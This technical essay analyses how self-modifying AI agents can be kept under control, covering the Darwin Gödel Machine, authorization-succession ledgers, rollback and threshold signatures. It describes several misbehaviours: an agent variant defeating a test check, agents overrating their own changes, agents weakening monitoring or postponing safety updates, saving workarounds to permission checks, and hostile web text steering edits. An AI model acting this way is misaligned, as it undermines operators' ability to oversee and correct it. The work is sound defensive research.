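Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox with time limits and limited network access. They let the agents change only their own Python code, and recorded each change in an archive so that they could trace a problem or return to an earlier version. They monitored the changes, found no sign of harmful behaviour, and didn't use any of the agents for real software development. However, they warn people who download the system that code written by the model "may still behave destructively".

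No person had to approve a change before the child ran or joined the archive. The sandbox limited the damage a bad change could do, but it didn't prevent later agents from inheriting the change.

Liu and colleagues used stricter isolation, with no network access and no write access to the host computer's files. They advise a new safety review before anyone gives such an agent access to production systems.

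### The cycle as a software supply chain

The table matches the usual roles in a software supply chain to the parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine, as inferred from how the system works.

| Job | Who does it | Does the agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Author | o1 proposes the change and the parent writes it | Mostly |
| Reviewer | Nobody before release, though researchers can read the changes | No |
| Builder | The outer program, which starts the child in a sandbox | No |
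| Tester | The outer program, using the benchmark's tests | No |
| Publisher | The outer program, which adds the child to the archive | No |
| Client | The child, which runs the new code when it becomes a parent | Yes |

The agent writes the code and later runs it, but the outer program decides whether to keep it, so a parent agent can't get a broken child into the archive by reporting that it works.

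Nobody reviews the child's changes, which is a weakness because the tests only measure whether it completes programming tasks. A change that also copied passwords into a log file would pass if it didn't lower the score. In the attack on keyv, malicious code similarly went through a genuine build because nobody had reviewed it.

The author and the tester are also less separate than they appear in the table. When o1 proposes a change, it sees the hidden tests that the benchmark uses for marking, so it could propose code written just to pass them. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of this. The best agent from SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, although it had never trained on those tasks. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by withholding the hidden tests while their agents evolved.

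In a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one variant improved its score by defeating a check instead of doing the task. Test results are independent evidence only if the agent can't interfere with the test.

Some successors let the agent take over more of these jobs. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite the procedure that plans their changes, which the original system kept fixed. This helped on tasks other than programming, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, where accuracy rose from 0% to 71%. The gain was this large partly because the first agent couldn't give its answers in the required format. The tests stayed fixed, as did the method for choosing parent agents in the main experiments.

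The Red Queen Gödel Machine also changes the program that scores its agents. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that this program stays fixed during each phase. At the end of a phase, a new scoring program can replace it, but only if it does better on trusted examples with known answers. The system then deletes the old scores. The agents' progress therefore still depends on the trusted examples, which come from outside the system.

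A personal agent may be subject to less outside control than these research systems. If it writes a skill, tries it once, saves it and uses it the next day, it is the skill's author, tester, publisher and user.

### Why an agent's signature on its own child proves little

Suppose each parent signed its children with its own key. Like a skill publisher's signature, this would identify the author without showing that the change was safe. A parent that misunderstood the task or followed an instruction hidden in a web page would still sign the result.

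Suppose 10% of changes are harmful and the parent signs everything it writes. Among signed changes, 10% are still harmful, so the signature has told the operator nothing about safety. Now suppose an outside test passes 95% of harmless changes and 20% of harmful ones. The share of harmful changes among those that pass is:

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

The test helps because harmful changes are less likely to pass it. Extra signatures from the grandparent and a sibling would add little because those agents run on the same model and share much of the same code, so they may miss the same flaw. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* bases the independence of approvals on who controls the approvers, so approvals from several identities under the candidate's control don't count as independent.

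Experiments support the need for outside evidence. Zhou and colleagues describe a study in which agents gave their own changes near-perfect scores while their performance on sealed tests stayed low or got worse. Letting an outside audit reject changes improved the results for all six models. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions another system, AIDE², that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

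### From proposal to rollback

Outside a laboratory, a change can affect real work as soon as the agent saves it. Zhou and colleagues recommend treating each lasting change as a governed update, which takes effect only if it passes a gate:

z′ = Apply(z, u) if Gate(u; v, p, ρ) = 1, and otherwise z′ = z

Here z is the agent's saved state, u is the proposed change and z′ is the state after the change. The gate's decision depends on the test results (v), where the change came from and who has authority over it (p), and where the agent may use it (ρ).

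For example, suppose an agent reads "03/04" on a British invoice as 4 March, and a clerk corrects it to 3 April. The update could then go through these stages:

1. **Propose.** The agent drafts a rule that the day always comes first.
2. **Validate.** The operator's tests apply the rule to older invoices. It fails on those from American suppliers, so the agent limits it to British ones.
3. **Authorize.** The head of accounts approves the rule, or an automatic policy does.
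4. **Scope.** The rule applies to the accounts team's agent and not to the company's other agents.
5. **Monitor.** The system records which version of the rule the agent used for each invoice, so the operator can trace later mistakes.
6. **Roll back.** If the rule causes errors, the operator withdraws it and restores the earlier state.

The gate should be stricter for changes that can do more damage. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a fact about one code repository may need only a narrow scope and a fresh check whenever the agent uses it. A new tool or a change to the harness may need tests on unfamiliar tasks and a working way to undo it. But if the gate is too strict, the agent loses useful lessons.

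Without good validation, an agent can learn from problems that never happened. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which a system added a permanent rule against a nonexistent violation in 15 of 60 runs. They also cite a study of EvoMap, a network where agents share what they have learned, which found that over 84% of approved items had passed quality control with tests that checked nothing. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on tests that arrive with a change.

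### Who approves lasting changes in current products

Zhou and colleagues' survey lists 14 coding products that keep changes between sessions. Most save notes, facts or skills, and a few can also change the harness. No public documentation describes any of them updating its model's weights from a user's repository. The table compares four of the products, based on the survey's account of their rules.

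| Product | What it can save | Who or what approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini CLI | Changes to memory and drafts of skills | The user, before the change takes effect |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Notes about a repository | Nobody beforehand, but the user can read and edit the notes |
| Prime Intellect's Prime Agent | Prompts, skills, memory and instructions for sub-agents | The survey mentions no approval step, only a revision history and rollback |
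| GitHub Copilot | Facts about a repository, with their sources | An automatic check against the current code before each use |

Gemini CLI's rule lets the user stop a hostile instruction before it enters the agent's memory, but only if the user reads each proposal. Claude Code interrupts the user less, but a bad note can influence later work before anyone has read it.

Mistakes in Prime Agent may spread further, because it can change more than its notes. A wrong note affects only the tasks for which the agent retrieves it, but a faulty rule about when to stop or what to check could affect every task. The revision history helps only after someone notices the problem. Copilot's check can catch a fact that is no longer true of the code, but it would be less useful for a learned preference that the code can't confirm, such as which supplier to pay first.

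### Why restoring a file is not enough

Researchers can return to an earlier Darwin Gödel Machine agent fairly easily, because each version is a folder of code that runs on an unchanged model. Most everyday agents keep their state in more places, and a change in one place can spread to others.

Suppose the invoice agent saves its first, faulty date rule on Tuesday without any tests, and the operator deletes it from the agent's notes on Friday. The table shows what might remain.

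| Part of the agent | What might remain after the deletion |
|---|---|
| Search index | A copy of the rule that the agent can still retrieve |
| Skills | A payment skill, written on Wednesday, that includes the rule |
| Dependencies | A different date library that the agent installed to apply the rule |
| Saved settings | A preset that loads the faulty skill in every session |

Zhou and colleagues say that a rollback must therefore restore the related indexes, dependencies and presets along with the visible memory or code. These parts also have to match. If the operator restores Monday's notes but keeps Thursday's index, the agent may search for notes that no longer exist. This resembles a mix-and-match attack, except that the operator caused it. One remedy, borrowed from TUF's snapshot file, would be to save all the parts at the same moment and record their hashes together.

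Restoring everything from Monday would also erase whatever the agent had correctly learned since then. To remove only the date rule and its effects, the operator needs a record of which skills and settings the agent derived from it.

Zhou and colleagues cite two studies that show how much harm can remain without such a record. In one, removing the original harmful skills restored only part of the lost performance, because later skills had inherited their errors. In the other, an agent copied parts of a malicious skill into new skills, which stayed in its library after the researchers removed the original. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent might save a way around a permission check as a skill. If developers later trained a model on the agent's work, the model could learn the same shortcut, and deleting the skill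 wouldn't remove it from the weights.

Reversing a change is even harder while the agent is working, because a task may be in the middle of using the component the operator wants to withdraw. DeepSeek Harness, which builds agents from interchangeable parts, can unload a part while the agent is running and undo the registrations that part made. According to Zhou and colleagues, complete guarantees of this kind are not yet standard.

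A rollback also doesn't determine which permissions the restored agent should have, and it can't undo what the agent has already done elsewhere. If the faulty rule led the agent to pay a supplier a month early, the operator still has to resolve the early payment with the supplier.

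## Authorizing each new version of a self-modifying agent

An operator who accepts a change to an agent still has to decide which permissions the changed agent gets. Letting it keep the permissions of the version it replaces fails once an agent can have more than one successor, because the successors together can exceed the original limits. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, by Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang, gives the example of an agent that may make payments of up to 100 units in total and run as one process. It produces two successors, each of which contains only harmless changes and stays within the original limits. If both inherit their parent's permissions, together they can spend 200 units and run as two processes.

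The mistake is copying the budget to both successors. Neither successor is faulty, so inspecting them more closely wouldn't help. Zhu and Wang propose a protocol called authorization succession, which divides one grant of authority among all the versions running at a given time. This addresses a problem Zhang and Zhang left open, since their fixed ceiling limits one changing agent but not a population of its descendants.

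### Why a hash is not a grant of authority

A hash identifies the contents of files. Two running copies of an agent have the same hash, so a rule that "the agent with this hash may spend 100 units" lets each copy spend 100 units. The hash also stays the same after the operator revokes the agent's permissions, so anyone who restores the old files has an agent that matches the old rule again. However, a harmless rebuild may change the hash.

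The protocol calls each authorized version a generation and gives it its own identity. The identity is a hash of the agent's files and settings, its parent, the grant its authority comes from, and a sequence number that the system never reuses. Two copies of the same files get different sequence numbers, so they are different generations with separate budgets.

In the table, G1 is an invoice agent, G2 and G3 are its children, and G4 is a child of G2.

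| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | One authorized version of the agent, with its own identity and permissions | G2 |
| Lineage | The chain of parents that links a generation to its original grant | G4, G2, G1 |
| Root grant | All the authority an outside party has given to G1 and its descendants, including what they have already used | 100 units |
| Population ceiling | The most authority that all active generations may hold at one time | 100 units |
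| Revocation cut | A permanent mark against one generation that also disqualifies its descendants | A cut on G2 also stops G4 |

A ledger outside the agents' control records all of this. Agents can take consequential actions, such as bank payments, only through a program called the broker. When G2 asks to pay a supplier, the broker checks that G2 is active, that nobody has cut it or any of its ancestors, that its permissions cover this payment, and that it has enough budget left. The broker approves the payment and deducts it from the budget in one step, so two simultaneous requests can't both spend the last 10 units.

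### Dividing a budget

When one generation splits into several, the protocol calls this a fork. For a parent p with a set of children N, the conservation rule for a budget is:

Σ B(g) ≤ B(p) − d(p), summed over every child g in N

B is the budget a generation received and d is what it has spent. In words, the children's budgets together can't exceed what the parent has left. The parent loses its authority as soon as the children become active, so it can't spend what it has passed on.

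The ledger also checks the whole family against the root grant R:

c + Σ b(g) ≤ R, summed over every active generation g

Here b(g) is the amount generation g has left, and c is the total that all generations under this grant have spent, including retired ones.

Suppose R is 100 and G1 has spent 25, so it has 75 left. A fork could give 45 to G2 and 30 to G3, because 25 + 45 + 30 = 100. If each child received the full 75, the total would be 175, and the ledger would reject the fork. If G2 spends 10 after the 45/30 split, total spending rises to 35 and G2 has 35 left, so the sum is still 100. When G2 hands over to G4, G4 can receive at most 35.

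The population ceiling matters when an outside party issues a new root grant. If the family has used its first 100 units and receives another 100, the ceiling still prevents the active generations from holding more than 100 at once. It doesn't limit the family's lifetime use, which could now reach 200 units and depends on how much the issuer grants.

Permissions are harder to divide than money. In the prototype, only one active generation may hold each permission, so G2 and G3 can't both be allowed to pay British suppliers. An operator who wants two agents to share that work would have to define narrower permissions, such as one for each half of the supplier list. The formal model can set how many generations may hold a permission at once, but the prototype doesn't implement this.

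Siblings might also combine permissions that are harmless separately. If G2 may read salary records and G3 may send messages to outside addresses, G2 could pass the salaries to G3 to send out. The protocol therefore defines a permission as covering a complete action, including the data's origin and destination, and requires a single generation to have permission for the whole action. This works only if the broker can tell that G3's message contains salary data.

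### Replacing one version with another

An operator might replace G1 by turning on G2 and then turning off G1. If the system crashes between these steps, both can make payments. Reversing the order could leave neither able to work. The protocol avoids both outcomes by making the change in one step after some preparation:

1. **Propose.** The ledger registers G2, which has no permissions yet.
2. **Certify.** An independent reviewer approves this exact generation.
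3. **Reserve.** The ledger sets aside the authority that G2 will receive. Until the replacement is complete, G1 can't make new payments.
4. **Commit.** In a single transaction, the ledger retires G1 and activates G2.

Every new payment request falls either before the commit, when only G1 can pay, or after it, when only G2 can. If a reply gets lost and the agent repeats the request with the same identifier, the broker returns the original receipt without deducting the money again. A fork skips the reservation, and the ledger checks and activates all the children in one transaction.

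Step 3 prevents G1 from spending money reserved for G2 in the ledger, but it also interrupts G1's work. The prototype has no timer that cancels old reservations, so if the replacement is abandoned, G1 could be unable to pay anyone until an operator intervenes.

### Revoking an ancestor

Suppose the operator discovers that G2 installed a malicious skill. G2 has already handed over to G4, which is on a laptop with no internet connection. The operator revokes G2, and the ledger adds G2's marker to a permanent revocation list. Every generation's record includes the markers of all its ancestors, so when the laptop reconnects and G4 tries to make a payment, the broker finds G2's marker in G4's record and refuses the payment. The operator doesn't have to find the laptop or send it a message. G3 keeps working because G2 is not its ancestor.

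G1 retired when it handed over to its children. This ordinary retirement doesn't affect them, but a cut on G1 would stop all its descendants.

G4 may still contain useful code. The operator can reuse it by starting a new lineage, which requires a new root grant from outside and a new independent review. But the protocol allows a new lineage only when no generation in the population is active, so G3 would have to stop too.

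The cut doesn't cancel actions that the broker has already approved. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how authority can outlast a revocation, for example through a queued message, a credential the agent gave to another program, or a reservation at an outside service. In the paper's tests, a scheduled action still took effect after either a cancellation or a cut. The action failed when the system combined the cut with a block at the service that carries it out. If a service can't show whether old requests are still pending, the paper's method reports the result as indeterminate.

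A queue can cause the same problem when the operator reduces an agent's permissions without revoking them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose trading limit falls while its approved order is waiting in a queue. Each approval carries a number that identifies the permissions in force when the agent received it. If those permissions have changed by the time the order reaches the front of the queue, the system rejects the order and the agent has to request approval again.

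### Rolling back without restoring spent authority

If G4 works badly, the operator may want to return to G1's files. The protocol treats the restored agent as a new generation, G5, with a new sequence number, a new review and G4 as its parent. Similarly, TUF lets a publisher reissue an old file under a higher metadata version number. G5 has the same code as G1 but only the budget that G4 passes on. If the family has spent 90 of its 100 units, G5 can spend at most 10. Approvals that have already been used cannot be used again. If the operator has cut an ancestor of G4, G1's files cannot be restored this way.

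In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) show what can happen without such records. They used Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, with a simulated bank that rejected any transfer whose reference number it had already seen. After each transfer, they restored the agent to its state before the transfer. In all ten trials the agent paid again with a new reference number, so the bank accepted the second payment. Ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates. In another test, the restored agent reused a manager's single-use approval. The server accepted it both times when it checked only the signature, but never when it kept a list of used approvals.

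The succession ledger would stop an agent from reusing an approval, but it might not stop the duplicate payment. The broker recognizes a repeated request by its identifier, and the restored agents in these trials generated new identifiers. An agent that paid a supplier 40 units could therefore pay the same supplier another 40, and the ledger would deduct both payments while keeping the total under 100. Zheng and colleagues suggest having a second language model compare each request after a restore with a log of earlier actions. They haven't built this, and the second model could make mistakes too.

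### Who may approve a successor

No agent can approve its own successor. The ledger uses a fixed registry of who ultimately controls each proposer and reviewer, and the reviewer's controller must differ from the proposer's. A reviewer that the agent started itself therefore can't approve its successor.

Zhang and Zhang never let an agent's test results or error rates raise the user's ceiling, because this evidence often comes from the same session that would benefit from more authority.

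The rule makes the approval independent but doesn't ensure a good review. The prototype stores a hash of the reviewer's evidence and the decision to approve, but it doesn't examine the evidence, so a careless reviewer who approves everything still satisfies the rule.

Reviewers also have to decide whether old evidence covers the new version. Shajari distinguishes between whether evidence is valid and whether it applies. A test report on version 17 of an agent may be genuine and up to date but provide little evidence about version 18. The operator could limit version 18 to making recommendations until someone tests it, or withdraw only the permissions that depended on the old tests. If version 18 has a new payment routine but reads invoices as before, it could keep reading them while payments wait for new tests. It could also keep all its permissions if the original tests were designed to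 cover this kind of change.

### How the proofs work

Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol preserves these limits under ten assumptions. They start with a single generation and an unspent grant, then go through each kind of step the ledger can accept and show that none breaks the rules.

Spending 10 units raises the amount spent by 10 and lowers the amount remaining by 10, so their sum stays the same. A fork replaces one budget with several that add up to no more than the original. The same argument applies when a child forks, so the limit holds however many descendants there are.

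The proof for revocation works by contradiction. Suppose the broker approved a new action by a descendant of G2 after the cut. The descendant's record must include G2's marker, and the broker rejects any record with a marker on the list, so it can't have approved the action.

### The tests

Zhu and Wang wrote 32 test cases and decided that 14 should be allowed and 18 refused. In 24 of the cases, the change is to one of six parts of the agent, such as its code, model setting or skills. Each part has four cases: a harmless rewrite, a reduction in permissions, an attempt to gain permissions and an attempt to weaken a safeguard. The other eight cases are an ordinary replacement, a new root grant and six attacks, including one in which two siblings claim the same budget. The researchers compared the protocol with four simplified rules.

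| Rule | Correct answers | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any action while the agent's session is open | 14 of 32 | Allows all 18 violations |
| Reject any agent whose hash has changed | 18 of 32 | Refuses all 14 acceptable cases |
| Check each successor separately against a fixed ceiling | 29 of 32 | Misses copied sibling budgets and two violations involving inherited authority |
| Revoke permissions along the chain of delegation | 23 of 32 | Misses nine cases involving weakened safeguards, siblings, overlapping versions or rollback |
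| Full protocol | 32 of 32 | None |

These scores are weak evidence of how the rules would perform in practice, because the same researchers designed the protocol, the cases and the simplified rules. The first rule allows everything and the second refuses everything, so their scores are just the number of cases that should be allowed and the number that should be refused. The fixed ceiling gets only three cases wrong, but its score would have fallen from 29 of 32 to 29 of 42 if the researchers had added ten more sibling attacks and it had missed them all. The perfect score shows that the program follows its specification in these 32 cases.

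The cases also test refusals of bad forks more than successful forks. None of the 14 acceptable cases is a fork. A separate set of 12 checks includes one successful fork, with 25 units used and 75 left for the active generations, as in the example above.

A recovery test stopped the program at 16 points while it was saving a replacement. After each restart, exactly one generation was active, the old one in 12 cases and the new one in four. The ledger was a file on one computer, so the test doesn't cover a ledger spread across several machines.

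A separately written checker accepted the records of all the original runs. The researchers then made 28 altered versions, for example by making a revoked generation active again, and recalculated the hashes so that the files looked intact. The checker rejected all 28, which shows that it examines more than the hashes, but the researchers chose the alterations themselves.

They also connected the protocol to two existing systems. One was OurArk, Zhao and Zhao's system for personal agents whose code, prompts and skills are kept in a versioned repository (*Code Is the Body*, 2026). Its agent Enoch can propose changes to itself, which a person must approve. For the test, OurArk's Genesis program created a descendant of Enoch. The broker then allowed an action by the descendant and refused the same action by its predecessor.

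The other system was the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers used its editing tool to make one change, which they had written themselves. They didn't run its evolutionary process, which would have required network access and an outside model. The broker again allowed the successor's action and refused the predecessor's.

Both connections replayed the same 32 cases, so they add little evidence about new situations. Each also used only one lasting descendant, so two real sibling agents never had to share a budget. Zhao and Zhao hadn't tested sibling branches in OurArk either. The public archive of the succession paper leaves out the test programs, so outsiders can't use it to repeat the experiments.

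### What happens if the assumptions fail

The most demanding assumption is that every consequential action goes through the broker. If the agent's notes contain a password for the company's bank account, the agent could pay a supplier directly. The ledger wouldn't record the payment, and a revocation cut wouldn't prevent it. The operator therefore has to keep such credentials where only the broker can use them.

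Perhaps few organizations are ready for this. In their review of agent authorization, Surapani and colleagues name enforcement at the moment of action and limits on the combined effect of many actions as the two main unresolved gaps. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), which tested how five agent frameworks resume interrupted work, proposes a repair that runs inside the agent's own software. It concludes that such a repair must measure which actions it intercepts rather than assume it catches them all. An operator could similarly try to make a payment by every known route and check that each attempt appears in the ledger, although this wouldn't reveal unknown routes.

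The broker also needs accurate information about what an action will do. If the owner of a remote tool changes its code so that reading an invoice also deletes it, the broker will approve the read without detecting the deletion.

Lineage records have to be complete because revocation depends on them. If G4's record omits G2, revoking G2 won't stop G4. If someone copies G4 and its credentials without registering the copy, the broker can't distinguish the copy from the original. The two share one budget, so they can't exceed it together, but two processes are running when the operator approved only one.

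Some agents also have more than one source. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), pairs of parent agents share their code changes and work records, and each parent uses the shared material to produce a child. The system solved 71.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced a similar number of agents without sharing. The succession protocol allows only one parent to pass on authority. It can record the other as a source of code, but cutting that other parent wouldn't stop a child that had copied a harmful change from it. The operator would have to find and cut the child separately.

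The ledger must never return to an earlier state. If an administrator restores it from last week's backup, the budget that agents have spent since then becomes available again, and recent revocations disappear. Zheng and colleagues cite a similar fault in HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a saved copy of the database.

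A generation's identity must also cover everything that affects its behaviour. The prototype records eight facts, including hashes of the code, the skills, the model setting and the rules for memory. It doesn't record the contents of the agent's notes, so a hostile instruction saved there wouldn't create a new generation or require a review. A provider could also replace a hosted model without changing the model setting.

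Finally, the proofs assume the ledger can verify who sent each approval, but the prototype doesn't check public-key signatures. It checks that the named reviewer and proposer have different controllers, and that the approval matches the exact generation. If an agent could send messages to this ledger, it could name the head of accounts as the reviewer and approve its own successor. A real deployment would need signatures from keys the agent can't use. Even then, anyone who stole a reviewer's key could approve a successor in that reviewer's name.

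## Which assumptions of update security hold for a self-modifying agent

TUF and similar systems assume that one party writes software and another installs it. They also assume that the installer wants the newest genuine version, and that the attacker either intercepts the installer's requests or has stolen a key. An agent that edits itself is both writer and installer, so some of the protection no longer applies. The table compares eight assumptions across the cases described so far, and its entries are inferences from those cases.

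| Assumption | Installed tools | Model updates | Self-edits | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client can't use the publisher's signing key | Holds unless the agent can publish packages | Holds for signed weights, but hosted models carry no signature | Fails if the agent can trigger signing or release | Approval by someone the agent doesn't control |
| Several signers are harder to fool than one | Holds for separate people | Holds for separate people | Fails if the signers are copies of one model | Reviewers who rely on different evidence |
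| The newest signed version is the right one | Usually holds | Often fails, because a new model may do some tasks worse | Fails, because versions can branch | A version that the operator names |
| The client tries to stay up to date | Usually holds, but an agent may postpone an update | Depends on the operator or provider | Fails if the agent controls its own updates | An outside installer and permissions that expire |
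| One signed list can cover every part | Holds for local packages but not remote tools | Holds for downloaded weights but not hosted models | Fails if the list leaves out memory | One release tested as a whole, with regular tests of parts that have no hash |
| Someone can list the components in advance | Fails if the agent finds tools while working | Holds | Fails, because a web page can shape an edit | Records of where each change came from, and limits on actions |
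| Publishers are careful and mean no harm | Fails in open marketplaces | Usually holds, but reviewers can't read the weights | Fails if outsiders can influence the edit | Outside tests and limits on access |
| The program that checks updates stays the same | Holds if the agent can't edit the installer | Holds if the agent can't edit the model setting | Fails if the agent can edit its tests or updater | Checks stored where the agent can't write |

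### Separating proposal from approval

Under TUF's rule, anyone who can get arbitrary files signed effectively has the key. Suppose the invoice agent writes a skill and sends it to a company server that signs and publishes whatever it receives. The private key is then compromised under this rule, even though the agent never sees it. Anyone who can plant an instruction in an invoice the agent reads may also be able to get files signed.

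How much the agent can misuse the key depends on which skills the server will sign. If the server signs only skills that pass tests the agent can't edit, the agent can misuse the key only with a harmful skill that the tests miss. If the head of accounts reads each skill before signing it, the agent can only request a signature. But a person who approves every request without reading it offers no more protection than the original server, which would sign any skill.

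The Update Framework's specification forbids online keys, which programs use automatically, for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install. An agent that signs its own edits as it works needs an online key. PyPI's design already accepts online signing, and operators of agents that edit themselves many times a day will be tempted to do the same. The risk is greater for them because the agent would be using the key to approve changes it wrote itself.

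Gong and colleagues recommend separating the authority to approve lasting changes from the ability to propose them. A coding agent could propose new skills, for example, but not change the security tests or expand its own permissions. The agent also shouldn't choose its reviewer or decide what the reviewer sees. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary of a change may approve a harmful file because the summary makes it seem harmless.

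### Three signatures from one model

A TUF threshold counts distinct keys, so three copies of one model can satisfy a 3-of-3 rule if each copy has its own key. How much protection the rule adds in that case depends on how often the copies make the same mistakes.

Suppose each reviewer approves 20% of harmful changes. If three reviewers must all sign and their mistakes are independent, 0.2³ = 0.8% of harmful changes get through. If the three always reach the same verdict, 20% get through, as with one reviewer. If only two of the three must sign, 10.4% get through when their mistakes are independent and 20% when they always agree.

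Copies of a model would probably fall somewhere in between, since their answers vary randomly and the operator can give them different instructions. As a simple model, suppose that all n reviewers share one verdict on a fraction s of harmful changes and judge the rest independently. If each reviewer wrongly approves a fraction p, the share that gets all n signatures is:

P = s × p + (1 − s) × pⁿ

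With p = 0.2 and s = 0.5, three reviewers let through 10.4% of harmful changes and ten let through 10.0%. The seven extra signatures barely help because they don't reduce the shared mistakes. An operator could estimate s by planting changes known to be harmful and counting how often the copies miss the same ones, but the estimate may not hold for other kinds of harm.

Requiring a threshold of copies to sign a change still protects against the theft of one key, a random error by one copy, or a hostile instruction in a document that only one copy has read. It protects much less against a hostile instruction in the proposed change, because every copy reads that. An attacker who can use one piece of text to persuade all three copies to sign anything effectively has all three keys.

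Samuel and colleagues addressed a similar problem by advising publishers to store keys separately and generate them with different software. The equivalent for reviewers is to use different models and, preferably, different kinds of evidence. For example, a program could replay last month's invoices and compare the totals, a check that persuasive arguments for a change can't affect.

Under the protocol in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, reviewers count as independent if different parties control them, so an agent can't create clones of itself to approve its successor. But a copy of the same model run by another company would count as independent, even though it may miss the same flaws. Gong and colleagues point out that a different verifier isn't independent if it has the same blind spots, and that shared training data can give reviewers similar biases.

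### An attacker's downgrade and an operator's reversal

An attacker and an operator may each return an agent to the same old files. The two cases differ in whether someone with current authority decided to go back. TUF and authorization succession both record that decision by giving the old files a new number.

TUF determines which files the client should install but not what the restored program may do. The succession protocol also limits the restored agent to the remaining budget.

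TUF accepts the old files if enough people sign the new list, but the succession protocol also requires a fresh review, because a version that was acceptable in March may have a flaw that attackers learned about in May.

Neither system's protection against unwanted downgrades works if the agent can change the record of which version is current. An agent with write access could lower the version number that a TUF client stores, even by accident, for instance by restoring a backup of its whole folder after a failed edit. The operator therefore has to store the number somewhere the agent can't write.

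It can also be unclear which version is older. TUF's metadata versions form a single sequence, but the Darwin Gödel Machine can create two children from one parent and later create another from an early ancestor. Neither a version's age nor its test score shows whether it should be running. An outside ledger can record the order of approvals, which the operator can use to decide which version is current.

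### Who gains from a missed update

An ordinary freeze attack harms the client by giving the attacker more time to exploit a flaw, so TUF can rely on the client to look for updates and report problems. An agent, however, might finish its task sooner by avoiding an update.

For example, the company might release a version of the invoice agent that needs a person's confirmation for every payment over 50 units. Installing it would interrupt the agent's current work and slow later payments. If training rewarded the agent for finishing tasks, it might postpone the update even though nobody was attacking it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them, so operators can't assume that agents will leave safeguards intact.

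An operator can also have good reasons to delay an update, but the agent shouldn't make that decision. A program outside the agent should install updates, and the broker (the program that checks the agent's consequential actions) should refuse requests from versions the operator has withdrawn.

### Whether an agent should stop when its metadata expires

When metadata expires, a TUF client reports a possible attack, but already installed software may keep running. This is reasonable for a text editor, but an agent with access to a bank account could ignore the warning and keep making payments.

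Requiring the agent to stop when it cannot check for updates would limit how long it could benefit from avoiding one. But anyone who can block the connection could then shut the agent down, and so could an ordinary network failure. Stopping immediately can also be dangerous, for example if the agent is halfway through moving a database.

A compromise is to withdraw only some permissions. After the expiry date, the broker could block payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, while letting the agent read files, save its work and bring unfinished tasks to a safe state. The operator would have to list the permitted closing steps in advance, because otherwise the agent could describe almost any action as necessary to finish safely.

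If the broker in the succession protocol can't confirm an agent's current permissions, it doesn't approve the action, however long the outage lasts. The proofs guarantee that an outage never creates extra authority, but not that work will resume by any particular time.

The operator must also choose how long permissions last. If the broker must renew them every day, a two-day outage stops payments for at least a day. If they last 30 days, an agent that avoids an update could keep its old permissions for up to a month. If the broker checks a central ledger before every action, the operator can withdraw an old version immediately, and expiry matters mainly for brokers that work offline. In every case, the broker must use a clock that the agent can't change.

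### Testing the parts as one release

TUF's snapshot file prevents an attacker from combining files that were never in the registry at the same time, but it doesn't show that anyone tested those files as a set. For an agent, that set includes the model, harness, skills and memory, which can be unsafe together even if each was approved.

Suppose developers remove a payment confirmation from the harness because version 3 of the model always asks the user before paying. The new harness passes its tests with that model. The operator later returns to version 2, which reads dates better but doesn't ask. The harness and the model are both genuine and have passed tests, but together they pay suppliers without confirmation.

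If each of the four parts has two versions, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. An operator who tests only the all-old and all-new sets leaves 14 untested. To prevent the agent from running one of those by accident, the operator can sign a list of the four parts' hashes for each tested release and have the program that starts the agent reject any other combination.

Test results for one release may not hold for the next. According to Gong and colleagues, it is an open problem which safety properties still hold when an agent's memory, model, tools and permissions change together, even if each change has been verified separately.

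Memory is hard to include in a release because it can change during every task. If the release covered all of it, the first new note would invalidate the approval. The operator could instead include only reviewed notes and keep new ones separate until someone checks them. Gong and colleagues cite EAL-Bench, a benchmark of how false memories of permission can lead agents to act without authorization. The broker should therefore never accept a note as proof of permission.

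A hosted model has no hash to put in the release, so the operator has to record the model's name and repeat the tests whenever its behaviour appears to change.

### Harmful publishers and publishers without keys

TUF delivers authentic files from any publisher the client trusts, even one who means harm, like the publishers of the malicious skills on ClawHub. Agents also depend on people who never publish software. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker who adds hostile text to a web page can influence an agent without changing its code, its model or the servers it runs on.

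That page's author has no signing key to revoke, and the page has no version number for a client to check. The operator could save a copy of the page and record its hash, but a matching hash would show only that the text hadn't changed, not that it was true or that the agent should follow it.

An agent can also read its own earlier output as input. Suppose the invoice agent reads a false claim about a supplier on a website and repeats it in a report that the company publishes. A month later, the agent finds the report and treats it as a second source. Recording the origin of every saved claim would show that the report's claim came from the same website, and would help the operator find everything that depended on it.

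### Gradual change through memory

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes authorization to act from authorization to become. An operator may control which files an agent can open and which payments it can make, but have no rule about how far its behaviour may change over time. Many small updates, each reasonable by itself, can then produce an agent that nobody approved.

Tallam divides an agent into five layers: its original training, later training for desired behaviour, its written self-description, its memory, and any changes to its weights after deployment. A score estimates how hard each layer is to govern:

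g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

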